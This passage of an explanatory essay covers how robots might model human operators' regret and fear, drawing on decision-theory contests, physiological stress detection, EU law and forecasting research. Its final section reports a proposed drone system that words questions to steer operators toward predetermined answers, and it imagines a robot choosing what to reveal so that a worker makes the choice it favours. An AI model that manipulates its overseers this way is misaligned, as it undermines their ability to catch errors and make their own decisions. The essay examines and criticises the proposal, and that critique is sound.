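| Avoid large regrets (convex Q) | Human | Robot |
| Make regret as unlikely as possible | Robot | Human |

A worker who avoids frequent regret makes the same choices here as one who maximises expected value. An experiment could tell them apart by lowering the cost of help in case A to 0.05. The expected-value maximiser would then choose help, since letting the robot try costs 0.10 on average. The worker who avoids frequent regret would still let the robot try, because that choice is less likely to cause regret.

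Fear of criticism could produce the same behaviour. In another experiment in his thesis, Loewenfeld had one participant choose a lottery on behalf of another, who then decided whether to pay a bonus. The second participants knew which lottery had been chosen and that the result was due to chance. They still tended to reward choices that had turned out better than the alternative, even though they rarely chose the inferior lottery for themselves. This made it profitable to choose an inferior lottery that usually came out ahead. Most participants anticipated the bias but chose the better lottery anyway, so the incentive had a limited effect. It might have a stronger effect on a warehouse worker who answers to a manager for every unnecessary intervention, and a robot could mistake the worker's fear of criticism for regret.

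### What prediction contests can show

Researchers can also compare theories by how well they predict new choices. One of the most successful is BEAST, short for "best estimate and sampling tools". According to *How Many Mechanisms?* (2026), BEAST values each option by adding together its estimated expected value, the average of one to three imagined outcomes, and random noise. The simulated person imagines these outcomes in one of four ways: using the real odds, treating all outcomes as equally likely, considering mainly whether they are gains or losses, or being pessimistic.

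The result is a mixture of four tendencies, one of which is "minimizing immediate regret". The others are to prefer the option with the best worst outcome, the one most likely to produce the better sign (a gain rather than a loss, for example), and the one that would be best if all its outcomes were equally likely. The regret tendency presumably comes from imagining outcomes with their real odds, since someone who imagines only one or two outcomes will usually favour the option that does better most of the time.

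Case A shows how BEAST differs from the convex Q. Suppose there is no noise and the worker imagines a single attempt using the real odds. Human help has a value of −0.15 − 0.15 = −0.30. If the worker imagines a success, the robot option has a value of −0.10 + 0 = −0.10, so the worker lets the robot try. If the worker imagines a drop, the robot option has a value of −0.10 − 1 = −1.10, so the worker calls for help. The worker therefore lets the robot try 90% of the time, whereas the convex Q predicts a call for help. In case B, the same calculation predicts human help 80% of the time, whereas the convex Q predicts that the worker will choose the robot. BEAST's success therefore does not support the convex Q, although descriptions of both models use the word "regret".

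According to *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions* (2019), a slightly extended BEAST won a 2015 contest to predict choices between gambles. No other theory from psychology or behavioural economics, including prospect theory, reached the top ten. A further contest, CPC18, used 270 problems, some of which tested how people's choices changed after feedback. *Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning* (2019) reports that all but one of the entries made some use of behavioural theory.

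*Predicting human decisions with behavioural theories and machine learning* (Plonsky, Apel and colleagues, 2025) presents BEAST-GB, the winner of CPC18. It combines BEAST with gradient boosting, a machine-learning method that adds up many small decision trees. On two large datasets, it predicted choices more accurately than dozens of behavioural models and than neural networks trained on extensive data. It also did well in experimental settings it was not trained on, which matters for a robot that switches from handling towels to handling glass.

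These results are good evidence that a theory of behaviour can improve prediction even when data is plentiful, but they do not show how much of the improvement comes from regret. BEAST contains three other tendencies, and BEAST-GB can learn corrections that belong to none of them. To measure the contribution of regret, researchers would have to remove the tendency linked to it, fit the rest again and see how much worse the predictions became. Even that would not show that people feel regret, because they could favour what usually works without any emotion. BEAST also uses settings for a whole population, whereas a robot usually has to predict one operator.

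Contest problems typically state prizes and odds in numbers, but an operator is more likely to hear that a grip "looks unsteady". *Predicting Human Choice Between Textually Described Lotteries* (2025) studies choices between gambles described in words. Some language models were trained directly on people's choices, and others were trained first on 20,000 artificial choices generated by BEAST. A model that learns directly from choices has no explicit regret term, so even perfect predictions would not show whether people felt regret.

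### Regret and loss aversion together

A person can compare an outcome both with a reference point and with what another option would have brought. Regret may therefore play a part even when prospect theory predicts choices better than regret theory, as it did in the study by Baillon and colleagues. They found no reason to give up transitivity, but they leave open whether comparisons between options also affect choice.

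The wheel experiment suggests that losses and regret can reinforce each other. Healthy participants sweated more when they saw that the rejected wheel had done better, and the difference was larger when they had lost 50 francs than when they had won 50. This reaction came after the choice, so it does not show that losses and regret also combine when people choose.

The warehouse cases can't separate regret from loss aversion, because loss aversion doesn't affect those choices. An experiment could separate them by changing the wording and the feedback independently. Describing the same outcomes as vases saved or vases lost can change the effect of loss aversion, but it leaves the differences between the options unchanged, so Q predicts the same choice. Hiding what the rejected option would have produced should reduce regret without changing any gain or loss. If an operator responds to both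 changes, the human model would need terms for both regret and loss aversion.

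## Can a robot tell that its operator is afraid, and what does fear change?

Hiding the outcome of the rejected option may reduce a worker's regret, but it won't help a worker who is afraid of the arm swinging past them. Fear is usually an immediate emotion, so the worker feels it before there are any outcomes to compare. The robot may also be causing the fear, and if it speeds up, it may increase the fear it has to predict. A regret model, by contrast, can treat the worker's Q as fixed while the robot decides whether to call for help. Regret theory also has a formula that experiments can test, but researchers have not agreed on a formula for how fear changes a choice.

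### Risk as feelings

Regret theory treats expected regret as one more consequence to weigh. In their risk-as-feelings hypothesis, Loewenstein and colleagues propose that a risky situation also produces feelings directly, and that these affect behaviour alongside the person's evaluation of the outcomes and odds. The feelings and the evaluation also influence each other. For example, noticing a poor grip can frighten the worker, and a frightened worker may judge the grip to be worse than it is.

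People's feelings about a risk can differ from their evaluation of it because feelings also depend on how soon the danger will arrive, how vivid it is and the person's existing mood. A vase swinging over a concrete floor may alarm a worker more than the same vase behind a screen, even if the chance of it breaking and its price are the same. Telling the worker the odds may not remove this difference. Loewenstein and colleagues cite experiments by Windschitl and Weber in which context affected how likely people felt an event was, even when credible experts had given them a number.

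Their diagram of the process also replaces "decision" with "behavior", because some reactions to risk hardly involve a decision. A driver who skids on ice and slams on the brakes has not compared braking with steering. A worker who hits the emergency stop when the robot arm swings towards them may not have compared options either. In that case, a model that assigns values to options would misdescribe what happened even if it predicted the stop.

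Removing the worker's fear might not improve their choices. Loewenstein and colleagues describe Antonio Damasio's research on patients whose neurological damage blocks bodily reactions to the options they are considering. These patients otherwise reason almost normally, but they make much worse decisions about risk.

### Three formulas for the same fear

The hypothesis does not specify how much a given amount of fear changes a choice, or by what route. Suppose again that a failed pick costs 1 and that a calm worker will pay for help up to the robot option's average cost. Fear could double the failure rate the worker perceives, make a failure feel twice as bad, or make every attempt unpleasant by an extra 0.10, whatever the odds. These invented numbers give the most the worker would pay for help:

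| | Robot fails 1% of the time | Fails 10% (case A) | Fails 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm worker | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Fear doubles the perceived failure rate | 0.02 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Fear doubles how bad a failure feels | 0.02 | 0.20 | 1.20 |
| Fear makes the attempt itself unpleasant | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.70 |

The penalty for helping is 0.15 in case A, so all three frightened workers step in, and an observer couldn't tell them apart by that choice. With a very reliable robot, only the last worker would accept a large penalty to help. With a very unreliable one, only the worker who dreads the failure itself would accept a penalty larger than the loss from a broken vase. Accurate information about the odds might reassure the first frightened worker, but the last one probably needs the robot's arm to move more slowly.

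There is some evidence that fear has an effect beyond the perceived odds. Loewenstein and colleagues report that Holtgrave and Weber (1993) modelled how risky people judged financial and health hazards to be. A model based on probabilities and outcomes fitted these judgements better once they added ratings of psychological qualities such as dread. However, the study measured judgements of risk rather than choices, and a person may still choose something they rate as very risky.

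### Does fear make people more cautious?

*Fear, anger, and risk* (2001) supports the idea that fear changes the perceived odds. It tests a framework by the psychologists Lerner and Keltner, in which an emotion inclines people to appraise later events in a particular way. Fearful people gave pessimistic estimates of risk and made risk-averse choices, while angry people gave optimistic estimates and made risk-seeking choices. This was true whether people already had the emotion or the experiment induced it.

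Angry people's estimates were closer to those of happy people than to those of fearful people, although anger and fear are both unpleasant. The proposed explanation is that anger involves a sense of certainty and control. If so, a robot needs to detect more than whether its operator feels good or bad.

Estimates and choices don't always change in the same direction, either. Loewenstein and colleagues describe experiments by Alice Isen and others in which a small gift, such as a bag of candy, put people in a good mood. Happy participants tended to think they were more likely to win a lottery, but they were much less willing to gamble. Isen's explanation was that they didn't want to spoil their mood by losing. A robot would mispredict a cheerful worker's choice if it learned only how likely the worker thought success was.

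Later experiments on fear and anger have had mixed results. *Revisiting the Effects of Anger on Risk Taking* (2017) cites one in which people made to feel angry took more risks in a gambling task than people made to feel afraid. That difference alone does not show which emotion changed people's usual choices. The type of risk may also matter. Kugler, Connolly and Ordóñez (2012), in *Emotion, Decision, and Risk*, studied fear and anger in bets on gambles and in bets on other people. It isn't obvious which kind of bet a worker is making when they trust a robot with a vase.

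*Fear From Afar, Not So Risky After All* tested whether the effect depends on psychological distancing, or viewing one's situation as an outsider would. In the first of three studies, people prone to fear took fewer risks and people prone to anger took more, but only if they didn't habitually distance themselves. Both relationships reversed among those who did. The discussion presents the second study as a replication for fear but describes the opposite pattern, with fear linked to less risk-taking in people who took a distant view, so the role of distancing is unclear. The third study induced fear or anger and found no overall difference between the two in risk preferences or risk estimates.

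*Relief from incidental fear evokes exuberant risk taking* used electric shocks to create fear unrelated to the gambles and found no clear evidence that frightened people took fewer risks. One possible reason is that fear seemed to make people treat probabilities more accurately, though the effect was not statistically significant. For example, if fear raised prospect theory's γ from 0.61 to 0.8, a 20% chance of a gain would count as 24% instead of 26%, and an 80% chance as 73% instead of 61%. Long shots would then look less attractive and likely wins more attractive, and the two changes could cancel out when averaged over many gambles.

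The same article cites an earlier study in which the threat of a shock made people avoid risk when a gamble could lose money, but not when it could only win. This matters in the warehouse, where every outcome is a loss. The article also suggests that a recent shock may turn some people's fear into anger, so a worker whom the robot has just startled might become less cautious.

Fear carried over from elsewhere is easier to study than fear caused by the decision itself, because the experimenter can change it without changing the gamble. Making a decision more frightening usually means changing what people believe about its dangers. Road-safety campaigns do this on purpose, by warning drivers what could happen to them. Carey, McDermott and Sarma (2013), in *The Impact of Threat Appeals on Fear Arousal and Driver Behavior*, combined 13 experiments with 3,044 participants in total. Data from 619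 of them showed that such messages had a large effect on fear (r = 0.64), so whether people saw a message accounted for about 41% of the variation in their fear. The effect on driving seems harder to predict, and the analysis was needed because earlier findings on it had been inconsistent.

A better test would compare each operator's choices when calm and when afraid. *Effect of real-world fear on risky decision-making in medical school-based students* (Wang, Chen and Xiao, 2023) put volunteers through both a calm and a frightening situation, gave them tasks that involved risk, and measured the stress hormone cortisol in their saliva. The odds were uncertain in one group's task and known in the other's. A warehouse version could have each worker choose between the robot option and the human option with the arm moving slowly, then quickly, while the failure rate and the cost of help stayed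 the same.

### What makes a robot arm frightening?

Experiments with industrial robots show fairly clearly that a robot's movements can cause stress. In *Assessment of Mental Stress on Human Operators*, Kato and Arai measured physiological responses in an assembly system in which a robot assists a person. Stress related to emotion increased when the robot approached faster and when it came closer. Adding voice guidance and an optical pointer to written instructions also increased stress, so more guidance does not necessarily make a robot easier to work with. In *Assessment of operators' mental strain induced by hand-over motion*, Fujita, Kato and Tamio studied the moment when the arm hands a part to the person, which requires them to be close together.

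Kulić (2005), in *Safety for Human-Robot Interaction*, seated 36 people in front of a robot arm that made 12 different movements in random order. In half of them, the arm picked something up at the side and placed it in front of the person. In the other half, it reached straight towards the person and withdrew. Each time, it moved at one of three speeds and followed a path from either a conventional planner, which only avoids obstacles, or a "safe" planner, which also reduces the danger from a possible collision. After each movement, participants rated their anxiety, calm and surprise from 1 to 5.

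Anxiety and surprise both rose with speed (correlations of 0.64 and 0.68). The two ratings also rose together (0.78), which would make sense if people fear movements they can't predict. But the experiment did not vary predictability separately from speed, so the surprise may have been a by-product of the fast movements.

Participants were less anxious with the safe planner, and its advantage depended on speed. However, the safe movements took between 1.6 and 2.4 times as long as the conventional ones at the same speed setting. The fastest reach took 3.8 seconds with the conventional planner and 6.5 seconds with the safe one. Participants may therefore have responded to the slower pace as much as to the safer path, and the extra time would be a drawback in a warehouse.

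The direction from which a robot arm approaches also affects how people feel. In *Evaluation of Affective State Estimations using an On-Line Reporting Device* (2009), Zoghbi, Kulić and Croft found that 26 people felt worse when the arm came at them head-on than from the side.

Participants in both experiments sat and watched, with no task to perform or choice to make, so the results concern only how they felt. A worker who feels anxious near a fast arm might call for help more often, work more slowly, or carry on as before but end the day exhausted.

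### From sweat and heartbeats to an estimate of fear

Rani, Sarkar and their colleagues had already used heart rate and other bodily signals to estimate stress in people playing video games. Kulić took a similar approach with the robot arm. Her program estimated arousal (how activated a person is) and valence (how pleasant or unpleasant they feel) instead of trying to identify fear directly. Anxiety would appear as high arousal with negative valence.

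| Signal | How the program interprets it | Limits of the signal |
|---|---|---|
| Skin conductance, which increases with sweating | A high or rising level suggests high arousal | 74% of people show this link |
| Activity in the muscle that draws the eyebrows together | High activity suggests an unpleasant feeling | Just over 80% of people show this link |
| Heart rate | A high or quickly rising rate suggests high arousal and an unpleasant feeling | Also depends on fitness, posture and physical activity |

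The raw signals differ so much from one person to another that the program first has to convert them to a common scale. For heart rate, it uses

h_n = (h − h_avg) / (h_max − h_min)

where h is the current rate and h_avg is the person's average. The program sets h_min at 0.7 times the average and h_max at 1.5 times. If a worker averages 70 beats per minute and is now at 84, then h_max is 105, h_min is 49 and h_n is 14/56, or 0.25.

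The program then applies 17 rules such as "if skin conductance is high, arousal is high". The rules are fuzzy, so a reading can count as partly medium and partly high, and the rules for both levels contribute to the estimate. Kulić gave each signal its own rules, because a rule that required both sweating and a fast heartbeat would miss people who show only one of them. She gave the heart-rate rules less weight because many things besides emotion affect the heart.

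Fear can cause movements that distort the heart-rate readings used to detect it. Some participants flinched when the robot's arm moved fast, and the sensor recorded the electrical activity of their muscles as extra heartbeats. The program therefore discards any reading more than 30 beats per minute away from the recent average.

Timing is another difficulty. The program smooths heart rate over three beats, which take 2.6 seconds at 70 beats per minute, and the fastest reach lasted only 3.8 seconds. By the time the smoothed signal shows alarm, the arm may already be on its way back. The robot can still make its next movement gentler, but the signal comes too late to prevent the first fright.

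When the program detects anxiety or stress, the robot acts to reduce it. Kulić used this information to change the timing of the robot's movements and to adjust its danger index, a measure based on the robot's distance from the person, relative speed and effective inertia. A camera also tracked the person's position and which way their head was turned. The robot doesn't need a model of what the person will choose, because it changes its movements in response to the distress itself, whatever the person does about it.

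### Do the estimates match what people feel?

*Physiological and subjective responses to articulated robot motion* (2007) reports a trial with 36 people and concludes that the signals and rules can detect arousal. Zoghbi and colleagues then checked the estimates against what people reported feeling while the robot was moving. Participants pushed a modified joystick forward for pleasant feelings, pulled it back for unpleasant ones and squeezed it to show arousal. The table compares these reports with the program's estimates.

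| Change in the movement | What people reported | What the program estimated |
|---|---|---|
| Faster | Higher arousal (p = .003) | Higher arousal when the arm came from the side, no significant change when it came head-on |
| Faster | Less pleasant (p < .001) | No significant change (p = .78) |
| Head-on instead of from the side | Less pleasant (p < .001) | No significant change (p = .08) |

The arousal estimate correlated at best weakly with people's own reports. It also did not respond to speed in the head-on movements, which people found more unpleasant and where a robot would most need a warning. The pleasantness estimate did worse, missing both of the changes that participants reported most clearly. Even if a detector's average arousal estimate for a group rises when the robot moves faster, the detector can still be of little use for deciding whether a particular worker is afraid now.

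People's reports are an imperfect standard, since someone may be unaware of their stress or reluctant to admit it. But participants' joystick reports of unpleasant feelings agreed strongly with a questionnaire they filled in after each movement, so the reports were at least consistent.

The match may be poor because the rules use only the signals' values at each moment. Skin conductance, for example, rises after a fright and then falls slowly, so the same level can mean that fear is building or fading. *Affective state estimation for human-robot interaction* (2007) describes a hidden Markov model, which treats the person's emotion as a hidden state that changes over time and infers it from the sequence of signals. The data for training and validating this model came from 36 people who watched a robot arm.

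A model that learns from examples may not work on people it has never encountered, a problem that hand-written rules largely avoid. If recordings from the same worker appear in both the training data and the test data, the model can score well partly by recognising how much that worker usually sweats. To find out how it would do with a new employee, researchers have to train it without any recordings from the people they test it on. The same applies to newer systems, such as the one in *Assessing operator stress in collaborative robotics* (Borghi, Ruo and colleagues, 2025), which combines several signals from wearable sensors.

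Even a program tuned to one worker must account for changes in that worker's signals over time. Gervasi, Capponi and colleagues (2023) used sensors to track operators' stress, mental workload and fatigue over whole shifts of repetitive assembly with a robot. Signals are much harder to interpret over a shift than over fifteen minutes in a laboratory, because skin conductance drifts and its response to a repeated event weakens. A flatter signal in the afternoon might mean that the worker has got used to the robot arm, or only that their skin response has weakened.

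### Fear, anger or concentration?

A more basic objection than these practical problems is that emotions have no dependable pattern in the face or body. The figures behind Kulić's rules support this objection. If 74% of people show the expected link for sweating and 80% for frowning, and the two are independent, only about 59% show both. The same sign can also have other causes. People frown when they concentrate, and Kulić recorded activity in the frowning muscle while participants were answering questions. A worker who frowns and has a fast pulse may be frightened, or may be reading a small label after carrying a heavy box.

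Confusing fear with anger is a more serious problem for predicting choices. Both usually combine high arousal with negative valence, so a system that measures only these may give the same reading for both. But in *Fear, anger, and risk*, the two emotions had opposite effects on people's choices. Even with a perfect reading on both scales, the robot could not predict whether the operator would call for help more or less often.

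A designer could reply that the robot may only need to detect that this worker's signals have shifted from their own baseline since the arm started to move, without naming the emotion. That is a much narrower task than recognising fear in anybody, anywhere. The method also suits this task, since Kulić got the best results when the program already had data from earlier sessions with the robot on how strongly a person's skin could respond.

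How well this reply works depends on what the robot does with the signal. Suppose a worker is distressed during 50 of 1,000 movements, and the detector notices 80% of these but also raises a false alarm in 10% of the calm ones. It gives 40 correct alarms and 95 false ones. If the robot responds by taking two extra seconds, the false alarms waste about three minutes in total, which seems worthwhile to spare the worker some distress. If it responds by calling for help in case A, each false alarm results in a loss 0.05 greater than letting the robot try would, for a total equivalent to nearly five broken vases. The false calls would also interrupt the worker's other jobs 95 times, which might make them angry.

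It may be simpler to let the worker signal distress. The joystick that Zoghbi and colleagues used to check the system was more informative than the system itself. A worker can't hold a joystick while lifting boxes, but a button on the wrist or a spoken "slower" would serve much the same purpose, without the need to infer distress from sweat.

### Emotion detection at work under EU law

Since 2 February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. The Act's preamble gives reasons similar to the objection above, including that people express emotions differently across cultures and situations, and that one person may express the same emotion differently at different times. It also mentions the imbalance of power between employers and workers, a concern that better sensors would not remove.

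In non-binding guidelines from February 2025, the European Commission interprets the safety exception as covering the protection of life and health, not property. The exception could reasonably cover a robot that detects panic to avoid hitting someone, but not one that detects anxiety to prevent damage to objects. The guidelines also rule out general monitoring of stress at work. The Act treats fatigue differently, as a physical state rather than an emotion.

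A human model fitted only to a worker's choices probably falls outside the ban. The Act defines an emotion recognition system as one that infers emotions or intentions from biometric data. The ban's wording doesn't mention biometric data, but the Commission's guidelines interpret it in line with that definition. A record of when a worker chose the human option is not normally biometric data, even if an engineer fits a curve to it and calls one of the parameters "regret" or "fear". But biometric data can include behavioural characteristics, such as the way a person walks or types. If the system also measured how the worker's hand moved towards the call button and inferred fear from the hesitation, the ban could apply.

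## Should a robot copy the operator's emotions, correct for them or only anticipate them?

Even if a robot has an accurate and lawful model of its operator's regret, its designer still has to decide how the robot should use the predictions. *Preferences and Utility*, part of the AI textbook at artint.info, accepts that prospect theory predicts people's decisions better than utility theory does, but says this doesn't make prospect theory the best rule for an artificial agent.

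In the textbook's example, one job pays $10,000 more and another offers an extra day of holiday each month. Andy and Bobbie don't mind which they get, so they toss a coin. Andy gets the money and Bobbie gets the holidays. The company then offers them $500 each to swap. Prospect theory predicts that both will refuse, because each now sees the swap mainly as a loss. A program negotiating for Andy could refuse because he would, or accept because he was indifferent between the jobs and would now be $500 better off.

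### Three policies for the call in case A

In case A, the regretful worker would pay 0.15 for help to avoid a gamble that costs 0.10 on average. The robot could respond in three ways:

| Policy | What the robot does | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the worker's choice | Calls for help | Costs 0.05 more per pick on average |
| Serve the worker's stated costs | Attempts the pick | The worker may regret one pick in ten |
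| Predict the choice and plan around it | Expects the worker to step in and arranges its work accordingly | Could lead to manipulation |

Copying the operator's emotions and acting on their stated costs lead to different choices only if the stated costs leave out regret. Suppose the vase costs $30 and help costs $4.50. If the worker says that a breakage, counting their regret, is as bad as losing $50, the robot option costs $5 on average. That is more than the cost of help, so the robot calls for help under either policy.

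Planning ahead can sometimes remove the conflict. If help is expensive mainly because the worker has to walk over, the robot could pick other goods until the worker is nearby. Should that reduce the cost of help to 0.05, calling would also be the better choice by expected value. University of Colorado Boulder's *Robot regret* (2025) describes robots that predict a person's actions and respond to them while they complete a task. (The regret in its title is part of the robot's algorithm, not the person's feeling.)

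### Why copy the operator at all?

One argument for copying is that teams coordinate better when their members share a mental model. Jiang and Wang treat this as "proved" by a 2000 study by Mathieu and colleagues, but that study was of human teams. In such research, a mental model usually means a person's understanding of the task and of their teammates. A surgeon and an anaesthetist can share that understanding and predict each other's actions without making decisions by the same rule. The finding therefore only indirectly supports having a robot adopt its operator's attitude to risk.

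A worker who knows that the robot attempts every pick with at least a 90% chance of success can easily predict what it will do, even if they would have chosen differently. Nikolaidis (2017) developed robots that coordinate with people through mutual adaptation. The robot estimates how likely the person is to switch to a strategy the robot has just demonstrated, and uses that estimate to choose its actions. He also modelled people who adapt to a robot without replicating its policy, and tested mutual adaptation in experiments with people. To show that copying itself helps, an experiment would have to compare a robot that copies the operator with one that follows a different rule the operator knows well.

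Regret also harms the person who feels it. Koon (2025) argues in *A Beautiful Mind* that people want emotional outcomes from a decision, such as feeling satisfied and avoiding regret, as well as practical ones. Jiang and Wang add that emotion can make people wiser, because people buy insurance when they are wary of disaster and the regret that would follow.

The insurance example applies to some robots better than to others. A household has good reason to pay more for insurance than its average loss, because a single fire could ruin it. The insurer can go by averages because it covers thousands of households. A warehouse that makes 1,000 picks is in much the same position as the insurer, so it gains little from a robot that copies the worker's caution. The argument for copying caution is stronger for a rare decision with severe consequences, such as whether to send a rescue robot into an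 unstable building.

Jiang and Wang also argue that because operators are responsible for how their robots behave, the robots should decide as the operators would. But this responsibility seems to justify letting operators choose the robot's decision rule, which need not match their own reactions. A worker who learns that their caution loses the equivalent of 50 vases per 1,000 picks may prefer a robot that is less cautious than they are.

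### Do people feel the regret they expect?

If people misjudge how much regret they will feel, a robot that copies their choices also copies the mistake. *Looking forward to looking backward* (Gilbert, Morewedge, Risen and Wilson, 2004) reports that subway passengers overestimated how much a near miss would bother them. It also describes a contest for a $40 T-shirt, in which students arranged household products by price in two ways and entered the arrangement they thought more likely to be correct. Some students predicted how much regret they would feel if the other arrangement was correct, or if both were wrong. Others received one of these results.

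Students expected to feel more regret after a near miss than after a clear loss, but those who narrowly lost reported no more regret than those who clearly lost. Gilbert and colleagues suggest that people feel less regret than they expect because they are so good at avoiding self-blame.

Fernandez-Duque and Landers (2008), in *Feeling more regret than I would have imagined*, challenged this finding. They pointed out that losers in the earlier contest got a consolation prize, a sticker worth about $1, and rated their regret three minutes after hearing that they had lost. Either the prize or the delay could have reduced their regret. In Fernandez-Duque and Landers's version, participants could win $10, there was no consolation prize, and people rated their regret immediately by marking a 225 mm line.

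Participants then played a card game with ten cards. Nine earned $1 each, and the other wiped out everything won so far. After turning over the number of cards they had planned, participants could stop or risk one more.

| Near miss | Average regret (0 to 225) | Refused another card |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined | 104 | 33% |
| Experienced | 146 | 78% |

People who experienced a near miss in a contest felt more regret than a second group, who only imagined it, had predicted. They also became more cautious in an unrelated gamble. The second group knew that no money was at stake in the contest, which might have lowered their predictions, but a third group, who played as real contestants, predicted even less regret (87).

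The difference is probably smaller than the table suggests. Fernandez-Duque and Landers excluded 12 of the 30 people who experienced the near miss for doubting that the games or the prizes were genuine. These 12 averaged 95 on the regret scale. With them included, the group's average would have been about 125.

Both studies could be right if regret is at first sharper than people expect but fades sooner. Sevdalis and Harvey also found mixed results in *Biased Forecasting of Postdecisional Affect* (2007). People who made reasonable offers in a negotiation and unexpectedly failed felt less regret than they had predicted, while students who got better marks than they expected felt slightly more regret than they had predicted. Sevdalis and Harvey nevertheless conclude that, when making decisions, people should discount the regret they expect.

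In case A, only a very large discount would change the decision. The worker's Q adds 4d³ to the plain difference between outcomes. Suppose this term represents the emotion the worker expects, and the emotion they actually feel is a fraction f of it. The net advantage of help is then

−0.05 + 0.23f

which is positive as long as f is above about 0.21. The worker would have to overestimate the emotion almost fivefold before calling for help became a mistake by their own feelings. The experiments show that people make errors in both directions, but a mark on a line doesn't reveal whether any error is that large.

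A robot that copies people's loss aversion may be copying a forecasting error. In *Loss aversion is an affective forecasting error* (2006), Kermer, Driver-Linn and colleagues compared how people expected to feel after losing money in a gamble with how they felt ten minutes after losing. People expected to be unhappier than they were. Kermer and colleagues conclude that losses outweigh gains more in people's forecasts than in their experience, because people underestimate how readily they will rationalise a loss and overestimate how much they will dwell on it.

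If a robot acting for a loss-averse person refuses an even chance of winning $30 or losing $20, it gives up $5 on average, possibly to spare the person pain they would hardly have felt ten minutes later. This is a better argument for correcting the operator's choice than case A. However, loss aversion plays no part in the warehouse cases.

### Choices an operator might disown

A worker who calls for help twenty times at the end of an exhausting shift may wish the next morning that the robot had handled half of those picks itself. If the robot learns from all twenty calls, it may mistake the effects of fatigue or fear for a lasting preference.

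The robot may still have reason to doubt the rested worker. Wilson and Gilbert (2005) report that people more often overestimate their future emotions than underestimate them, but calm people may underestimate an intense state. For example, shoppers who have just eaten underestimate how much they will want ice cream later in the week. A worker who sets the robot's rules on a quiet morning may likewise underestimate how frightening a fast arm will be in a crowded aisle.

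Before the robot learns from the worker's decisions, a designer could ask the worker to review a sample of them when rested, with a record of what was happening at the time. This would be reasonable for decisions about vases. But the robot should obey an emergency stop at once, no matter how frightened the person pressing the button is, because an unnecessary stop usually does little harm and ignoring a necessary one could injure someone.

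### Does regret change when a machine is involved?

People tend to feel less regret about choices they didn't make, so a robot that decides for the worker may reduce the regret that the rule it copied is meant to avoid. Two studies examined a related case where a machine gives advice and a person decides whether to follow it.

Beretta, Zancanaro and Lepri (2019), in *Following wrong suggestions*, asked people to imagine replacing a broken phone. In the scenario, they go to the shop intending to buy one model, buy another on the advice of either a shop clerk or an algorithm-based website, and later realise that their original choice would have been better. Participants rated their feelings on ten-point scales, then rated them again as if a year had passed.

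| Responsibility for the choice | After the clerk's advice | After the computer's advice | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| First rating | 8.4 | 6.6 | .09 |
| Imagined a year later | 8.1 | 6.4 | .043 |

Beretta and colleagues found no significant difference in regret, disappointment or guilt. They warn that people who feel less responsible after a computer's advice may make riskier choices. But they kept only 38 of their 85 participants, excluding most of the others for inconsistent answers or slow completion. They also compared several feelings at two points, so a single p-value just below .05 could easily be due to chance.

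*AI Advisor or Human Expert*, a larger study from Kozminski University, also found no overall difference in regret. Stachowicz and Idzikowska analysed answers from 212 of the 366 people they recruited. Participants read stories about someone buying airline tickets or a winter jacket, or investing in shares. In each story, the person followed or rejected advice from an AI algorithm or a human expert, and the result was bad.

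When the person had followed the advice, average regret did not differ significantly between the algorithm (4.10 out of 5) and the expert (3.96, p = .146). Disappointment did not differ overall by source either. Yet participants were more willing to use the expert again than the algorithm (3.00 against 2.71, p = .004). A worker's willingness to rely on a robot after a mistake may therefore depend on more than how much regret the mistake caused.

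The regret scale was too unreliable to rule out an effect of the source. It averaged answers to two statements, which should rise and fall together if both measure regret. Cronbach's alpha, a measure of this consistency, ranged from 0.26 to 0.51 across the regret and disappointment scales. Researchers usually look for at least 0.7.

The design also cannot separate the effect of following advice from the effect of receiving bad advice, because the advice was wrong whenever the person followed it and right whenever they rejected it. Participants were far less willing to reuse advice when the person had followed it (1.95 against 3.75), as we would expect if they judged the advice only by its accuracy.

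These studies don't justify lowering a robot's Q by any particular amount when it decides for the worker, because they used imagined purchases and the person always made the final decision. Earlier research that Fernandez-Duque and Landers cite found that people underestimate how much they will regret following bad advice and overestimate how much they will regret refusing good advice. Both errors would encourage a worker to accept a robot's recommendation. Koon suggests that opaque AI systems may make matters worse, because people may be more likely to regret decisions they can't justify.

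### Using the model to steer the operator

A robot that predicts an operator's choice can also try to change it. De Souza and colleagues propose a system that chooses the wording of a question to "induce" the decision that its operational guidelines require.

Their experiment shows how this might work. Twenty graduate students supervised simulated drones and made 1,982 yes-or-no decisions, with ten seconds for each. In the earthquake mission, a drone might report a 60% chance that a first-aid kit would be useful or a 40% chance that it would be wasted. The two statements mean the same thing, but the curves that de Souza and colleagues fitted to the answers imply different shares of "yes":

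| Chance that the kit is useful | "Yes" after positive wording | "Yes" after negative wording |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 7% | 17% |
| 50% | 91% | 75% |

The proposed system would use positive wording to get a "yes" and negative wording to get a "no". According to these curves, that would work at even odds, but at 20% negative wording produces more "yes" answers. The reversal may be due to chance, since the estimates are imprecise, but a designer still can't assume that negative wording always discourages people. The model was also of little use for deciding whom to steer in the earthquake mission, because it predicted "yes" almost every time when the odds were between 40% and 60%.

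One defence of the proposal is that every question has to be worded somehow, and that an operator with ten seconds to answer may not follow guidelines they accept. But the drone could report both figures, a 60% chance that the kit will be useful and a 40% chance that it will be wasted. The same precaution may be useful outside robotics, since *Designing Human-AI Systems* (2024) warns that framing may also influence recruiters who use AI tools.

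Steering the operator also weakens the reason for having one. De Souza and colleagues note that people supervise autonomous systems partly to deal with unforeseen situations and ethical concerns. If the drone's estimate is wrong or the guidelines don't fit the situation, the operator may be the only one who can notice. The operator is less likely to notice if the system words its question to get the answer it has already calculated, but is still responsible for the result.

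A robot with an accurate model of regret could steer a worker's choice without changing any wording. In case B, for instance, a worker who feels regret but no rejoicing switches to human help when the robot's result is hidden, so a robot could get the choice it was designed to favour by deciding what to reveal. Koon recommends tools that help people examine the evidence and trade-offs and leave the conclusion to them. In the warehouse, such a tool might show the odds and both costs in the same way every time, whatever the robot predicts the worker will do.

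De Souza and colleagues plan to test their system in operation and hope it will achieve better overall results than one that doesn't choose how to word its questions. A fair test would also tell operators afterwards how the system had worded the questions, and ask whether they still stood by their answers.
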